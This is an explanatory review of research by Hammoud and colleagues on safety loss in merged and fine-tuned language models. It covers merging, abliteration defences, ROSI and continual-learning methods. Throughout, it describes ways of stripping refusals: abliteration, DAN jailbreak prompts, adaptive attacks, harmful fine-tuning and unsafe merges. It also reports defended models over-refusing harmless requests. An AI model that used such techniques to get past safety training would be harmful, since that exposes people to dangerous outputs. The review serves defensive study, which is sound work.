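
The quality of the domain data also made a large difference. Hammoud and colleagues repeated the LLaMA merge with TIES, replacing the synthetic data with questions from existing datasets. The score without safety data rose from 79.8 to 89.7, while the score with safety data only rose from 96.0 to 96.2. This reduced the benefit of adding refusals from 16 points to 6.5. In the original experiments, EvoMM's lower safety also came with no gain in expertise, since the grid search matched or beat its accuracy on domain data in all three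 DARE-TIES merges. A developer with good test questions would probably lose less safety, and gain less from adding refusals, than the headline comparison suggests.

The remedy also restores only part of the lost safety in some cases. The Mistral–MAmmoTH merge reached about 78, still 13 points below Mistral alone. This is unsurprising, because the search can only change how it mixes existing models. In the two-number example, keeping refusal at 0.8 requires setting the task weight to zero, which gives up the expertise.

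Differences of two or three points probably don't mean much. The LLaMA merge scored 95.6 when Hammoud and colleagues used 200 questions of each kind, 93.0 with 500 and 96.0 with 1,000, though more data should not lower the score.

A larger concern is that LLaMA-Guard-2 both selected the refusals for the safety data and graded the finished models. The test prompts were different, but any systematic errors in the classifier would affect both stages. A second classifier or human graders could have checked for this.

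The alignment score also can't detect excessive refusals, since a model that declined every request would score 100. Hammoud and colleagues measured expertise with multiple-choice and other fixed-answer tests, which might not show whether a merged model refuses ordinary medical questions. A merged model could therefore score well on both safety and expertise but still be frustrating to use.

Hammoud and colleagues note that at least one model in the pool must already be well aligned, or there are no good refusals to copy, and that the models must share the same architecture and chat template, the format that marks who is speaking in a conversation. They recommend testing every model before merging it, and warn that their method could lead users to believe a merged model is perfectly safe when it isn't. They also suggest that other ways of changing weights could damage safety, including compression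 and federated learning, in which a central server repeatedly combines models trained by different clients.

### Later tests of the claim

All the merges in the 2024 paper included at least one poorly aligned model, so the experiments can't separate the effect of that model from the effect of merging itself. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that merged models can be vulnerable to prompts designed to get around safety training even when every parent model is well aligned, and traced the risk to the parents' shared base model.

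In August 2026, Ma and colleagues compared the effects of adding a harmless mathematics skill and a harmful uncensored model to three base models. They used four merging methods and five task weights, which produced 120 merged models. They gave each one 400 harmful requests and counted a reply as harmful only if two classifiers both labelled it harmful.

Two of the base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, started with harmful reply rates of 20% and 17%. Adding the uncensored model raised these to as much as 61% and 54%. Adding the mathematics skill instead lowered the starting rates slightly, though Ma and colleagues traced most of the drop to how the classifiers scored copyright requests. The third base model, a version of Mistral, started at 48%, and both additions raised its rate. For a given addition and task weight, the four merging methods gave nearly identical results.

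So a bad model spoils a merge, as Hammoud and colleagues had found, but a harmless skill can also damage a base model whose safety training is weak. The Mistral result also shows how much these scores depend on the test, since an earlier version of the same model had scored above 91 in the 2024 paper, which used different prompts and a different judge.

An unsafe parent model doesn't always determine how the merged model behaves, either. In July 2026, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues merged two versions of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model (*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*). They had trained one to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. The other had learned to rate medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm and almost never refused anything. The figures below are percentages.

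| Model | Refuses harmful prompts | Rates harm correctly | Answers harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 28.7 | 0.3 | 92.9 |
| Trained to refuse | 88.0 | 0.8 | 73.8 |
| Trained to rate harm | 0.8 | 77.0 | 100.0 |
| Four merged models | 81.1–85.3 | 0.6–12.9 | 72.9–81.0 |

Merging preserved refusal almost fully but removed nearly all of the ability to rate harm. Even the best merged model rated harm less accurately than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. The merged models also failed to answer 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, the problem the 2024 alignment score could not detect.

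Choudhary and colleagues think the size of the task vectors explains the result. The refusal model had trained on far more examples than the other model, and its task vector was four to five times as large in each layer. The two vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they weren't simply cancelling each other out. When the researchers cut the refusal data to match, DARE-TIES favoured the other skill, with refusal falling to 29.2% and correct ratings rising to 20.0%. But the other three methods still got at most 10.5% of ratings right, so size is probably only part of the explanation. The study covers one small model and one pair of skills, always merged in equal proportions.

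It also offers some support for the idea that merging can break abilities that depend on many weights working together. Choudhary and colleagues identified which attention heads, small components that move information between words, the rating model needed for its task. After merging, 49% to 65% of those heads were still necessary to the model's performance, but the model could no longer rate harm.

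A merge can lose safety even without a harmful expert. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes mixing safety-trained versions of Gemma and Qwen with their own untuned base models. Scores on a toxicity test fell as the base model's share rose, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model. That may hold for these two models, but it isn't a general rule, since some of the 2024 merges scored below all their parents.

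Merging can also improve safety if the added model is safe. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses it to repair models that became less safe during fine-tuning. It compares each layer's changes with the direction of the original safety training and, where the two differ too much, mixes in the corresponding layer of a model trained on safe replies. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics raised its rate of harmful replies on one test from 11.3% to 28.3%. SafeMERGE lowered the rate to 8.8% without reducing mathematical accuracy.

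Most of this evidence, including the 2024 paper's, comes from fixed lists of harmful prompts. Ma and colleagues criticize Hammoud's alignment score for relying on such a list, because a real attacker can keep changing a request until it works. Their merged mathematics models built on Qwen and on Llama looked similarly safe on the fixed list. Under one form of attack, however, the Qwen merges gave harmful replies 66% to 76% of the time, and the Llama merges 22% to 24%. Much of the weakness came from the base models, so a developer who checked only whether merging had changed the score could miss it.

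Testing the parents separately isn't enough either. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* that parents which each look safe can still produce an unsafe merge. Researchers who develop merging methods for other purposes now give similar warnings. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026), for example, describes merged models that may lose some safety behaviour because they take their higher layers from a base model, and recommends testing the merged models themselves before use.

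## 2025 and 2026: keeping language models safe after release, the dissertation and OpenAI

In 2025 Hammoud co-wrote three papers on keeping or restoring a model's refusals after its original safety training. The merging paper dealt with developers who weaken a model's safety by accident, but anyone who holds a model's weights can also weaken it on purpose. Some alterations, which researchers call abliteration, remove refusals while leaving most other abilities intact. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

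### Refusals that explain themselves

Most models refuse requests in nearly the same words every time, usually opening with an apology or "I cannot". Hammoud and three colleagues suggested in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (May 2025) that this uniformity concentrates refusal in a small part of what the network computes, where it is easy to remove. Harethah Abu Shairah, also at KAUST, was the first author and Hammoud the second.

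Their defence is to train the model to refuse at greater length. Each reply starts with a neutral overview of the topic, then declines the request, then gives ethical reasons. They hope this will make refusal depend on more of the network, so that removing it would damage other abilities.

GPT-4o wrote such replies to 4,289 harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned three small open models on these examples, adding 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers to keep the models useful. They then attacked the original and defended versions, choosing for each model the most damaging form of the attack that left at least 70% of its replies well-formed. The table gives percentages for refusal on 550 harmful questions, for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and for coherence, the share of well-formed replies.

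| Model | Refusal before attack | Refusal after | MMLU before | MMLU after | Coherence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary | 100.0 | 20.7 | 47.5 | 46.8 | 100.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, defended | 100.0 | 92.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 93.1 | 15.1 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, defended | 100.0 | 90.9 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary | 93.8 | 13.6 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 100.0 |
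| Qwen2.5-1.5B, defended | 100.0 | 96.7 | 59.6 | 54.4 | 96.2 |

Refusal rates fell by 78 to 80 points in the ordinary models and by at most 9.1 points in the defended ones. The defence lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points before any attack. After the attack, the defended models became less coherent, and two of them lost about five points of MMLU. These larger losses leave the attacker with a less capable model, and are what one would expect if refusal had become entangled with other abilities.

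A language model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged the refusals. The researchers also graded the attacked models with Llama Guard 3, a second check that the merging paper lacked. By that measure, the models' refusal rates were between 89% and 95%.

The evidence for why the defence works is weaker. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between a model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack reduced this distance by 38% in the ordinary model and 13% in the defended one, and they attribute the defence's success to this smaller reduction. But in Llama-2, the distance after the attack was larger in the ordinary model than in the defended one (83 against 61), even though the ordinary model refused far less often.

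The experiment also has no control group trained on short refusals to the same 4,289 requests, so some of the protection may come from the extra safety training and not from the explanations. The researchers did not test whether the defended models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. They acknowledge that users may find the refusals too long.

In a later paper, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with sets of refusals that used from one to sixteen different openings, and fine-tuned a small model on each set. The model lost less of its refusal under attack when the openings were more varied. Extended refusals also have varied openings, because they begin by describing the topic, and this variety may matter as much as the reasons they give. Labunets thinks varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence.

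### Rival defences in 2026

Three rival defences appeared in 2026, but none of the papers introducing them included extended refusals in its main comparisons. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) cites extended refusals but tests against four other methods. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) compare their defence with trained alternatives such as Circuit Breakers and ReFAT. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison, covering seven defences, five attacks and eight models. They also note that the 2025 paper tested extended refusals against one attack, with no rival defences and no repeated training runs.

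Other defences did worse in that benchmark than their own papers would suggest. In the original tests, Truong's defence made both models refuse more often after an attack. When Brugere and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-7B, it kept harm low, but only 54% of the replies were coherent, against 99% without the defence. On a measure combining harm, reply quality and knowledge, every defence except their own scored worse than no defence on at least one of the eight models. They designed both the benchmark and the winning defence, so someone else needs to confirm its first place, but the results still suggest that success in a paper's own tests is a poor guide to how a defence will rank.

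An attacker who keeps adapting to the defended model is also much harder to stop. On Llama-3-8B, the defence by Muhamed and colleagues held the standard attack to a 1.8% success rate, but an adaptive attacker reached 65%. The best trained alternative allowed 58%. Abu Shairah and Hammoud did not test this kind of attacker.

Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Brugere and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-1B, and after 100 training steps the models with each of the seven defences scored within 0.07 of the undefended model on a harm scale from 0 to 1. There is no particular reason to expect extended refusals to do better, though they might.

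### Strengthening refusal without training

Extended refusals require fine-tuning. In *Turning the Spell Around* (August 2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues proposed rank-one safety injection (ROSI), a way to strengthen refusal that takes less compute. Abu Shairah and Hammoud contributed equally.

ROSI uses 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests to estimate which internal activity goes with refusal. It then makes a small permanent change to the weights that pushes the model towards that activity. A network stores its weights in large tables, and "rank-one" describes how few numbers are needed to specify the change to a table. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank-one change takes 8,000 numbers to specify, although it can alter all 16 million entries.

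The researchers applied ROSI to nine models that already had safety training. All nine then refused more harmful requests, with the largest rise in Yi-6B, from 81.3% to 99.5%. MMLU scores moved by at most 0.6 points. Most of the models answered slightly fewer harmless requests, and the rate for the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, fell from 98.6% to 91.4%. For many uses, that loss outweighs the gain in safety, since most people ask chatbots harmless questions.

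ROSI also made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. In one collection of jailbreaks, the share that worked on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. Qwen2.5-3B also improved, but 61.5% still worked on it.

Four "uncensored" models from the Dolphin series were a harder test, because their makers had trained them to ignore safety. They showed too little refusal for ROSI to measure, so the researchers instructed them to reject harmful requests, took the measurement, changed the weights and then removed the instruction. The last column below gives the success rate of DAN, a family of jailbreak prompts. All figures are percentages.

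| Dolphin model | Refusal before | Refusal after ROSI | After ROSI, no temporary instruction | DAN success, before and after ROSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 23.5 | 46.0 | 18.4 | 90.3, 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0 | 86.0 | 33.6 | 90.3, 44.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8 | 100.0 | 88.9 | 90.3, 82.3 |
| Mistral-24B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 47.8 | 80.7, 64.3 |

Without the temporary instruction, ROSI made three of the four models less safe. With it, the 8-billion-weight Llama model refused every plainly harmful request but complied with 82% of the DAN jailbreak prompts. Abu Shairah and colleagues say that ROSI should not be used alone to defend against jailbreaks, and recommend combining it with separate safety classifiers.

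ROSI and extended refusals are in some tension, because ROSI relies on refusal being concentrated enough to find and strengthen, while extended refusals are meant to spread it out. Someone who holds the weights could probably remove the refusal that ROSI adds in the same way as before. ROSI therefore seems more useful for developers who host a model themselves, or who want to repair one before using it, than for protecting published weights.

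### Safety as something a model can forget

A company that keeps a model's weights private may still let customers fine-tune the model on their own data, which can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests even when the data are harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats this loss as catastrophic forgetting, with safety as the old task and the customer's data as the new one. Hammoud had studied the same problem in image classifiers. Lama Alssum and Hani Itani contributed equally to the paper, and Hammoud is third of six authors.

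They first trained models for safety on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Then they fine-tuned the models on mathematics, on judging whether film reviews are positive, or on writing code. They compared three families of continual learning methods:

- **Regularisation** limits how far fine-tuning can move the model. EWC penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for safety. LwF keeps the model's internal state on the customer's data close to that of the safe model.
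- **Memory** methods keep some safety examples. A-GEM uses them to cancel the part of an update that would make safety worse. Refresh Learning replays them and adds a brief "unlearning" step. DER stores the safe model's outputs as well as the examples.
- **Merging** combines the changes from safety training and fine-tuning afterwards. The method they tested, MagMax, builds on task vectors and keeps whichever change to each weight is larger.

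DER, short for Dark Experience Replay, did best overall in their judgement. It minimizes

$$L_{\text{user}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{user}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, $x$ is a stored unsafe request, $z$ holds the scores the safe model gave to possible next words, and $f_\theta(x)$ holds the current model's scores. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the old behaviour counts. Suppose the safe model scored "Sorry" at 5 and "Sure" at 1, and after some fine-tuning the scores are 2 and 4. The penalty from those two words is $3^2+3^2=18$, and training pushes the scores back towards refusal.

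The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that LLaMA2-7B answered unsafely after fine-tuning, averaged over three test sets. In the last three columns, a tenth of the customer's data was harmful. Lisa is an existing defence that also uses safety examples during fine-tuning.

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Mathematics, 10% harmful | Reviews, 10% harmful | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
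| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 8.7 | – | – | – |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 9.3 | – | – | – |
| LwF | 2.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Lisa | 0.0 | – | 1.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |

Training on harmless mathematics problems alone made the model answer two-thirds of harmful requests. DER almost eliminated this, but lowered the share of problems solved from 24.8% to 22.0%. The memory methods did best on harmless data, and merging was clearly weaker.

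DER's advantage over Lisa is less clear than Alssum and colleagues suggest when they write that DER outperforms existing defences. When 10% of the data was harmful, Lisa had fewer unsafe replies on mathematics and code, though DER kept slightly more of the new skill on both. When 30% was harmful, 4.8% of the mathematics model's replies were unsafe with DER, against 7.1% with Lisa and 59.9% with LwF. DER also had fewer unsafe replies than Lisa on Mistral-7B (7.1% against 19.5%). On Gemma-2B, Lisa was safer but solved far fewer problems.

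LwF's rates are the same to the decimal with and without the harmful data in all three tasks, which may be a copying error.

Another drawback of DER is that models trained with it refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The rate was 9% to 24% with Lisa and no more than 3% with LwF.

DER's success is compatible with Hammoud's 2023 budget experiments, in which simple replay beat distillation. Distillation lost there largely because it had to keep running the old model, whereas DER stores the old model's outputs in advance. DER also needs very little storage. With 50 safety examples instead of the usual 250, unsafe replies on mathematics rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. The method assumes that the company controls the fine-tuning, so it can't help once someone has downloaded the weights.

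### Other work, the dissertation and OpenAI

Hammoud also co-wrote language model papers on topics other than safety. *Train Long, Think Short* is about getting models to reason well in fewer words, and *Reasoning Vectors* uses task vectors to transfer reasoning ability from one model to another. *Hala* is a family of Arabic language models, and *AraLingBench* tests models' Arabic language skills. *TAPS* (2026) is about generating text faster.

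His dissertation, *The Three Pillars of Practical Machine Learning*, mostly covers his earlier work. In the abstract that KAUST published, he argues that large models remain hard to use in practice because the world keeps changing, computing resources are limited and the models' behaviour isn't reliably safe. The three pillars are adaptation, efficiency and trustworthiness.

The dissertation draws on two of the 2023 papers for adaptation, the study of continual learning on a computing budget and the one that introduced near-future accuracy. It draws on the work on learning new classes from their names alone and the study of pretraining diversity for efficiency, and on the merging paper for trustworthiness. None of the three 2025 safety papers appears in the abstract, perhaps because Hammoud was not sole first author of any of them, though he also shared first authorship of some of the studies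 that do appear.

KAUST scheduled Hammoud's defence for 16 June 2026, from 14:00 to 16:00, but its notice does not give the outcome. His biography on KAUST's site describes him as both a Ph.D. candidate and "currently a Member of Technical Staff at OpenAI", so he probably took the job before receiving the degree. The biography does not include his start date or team.
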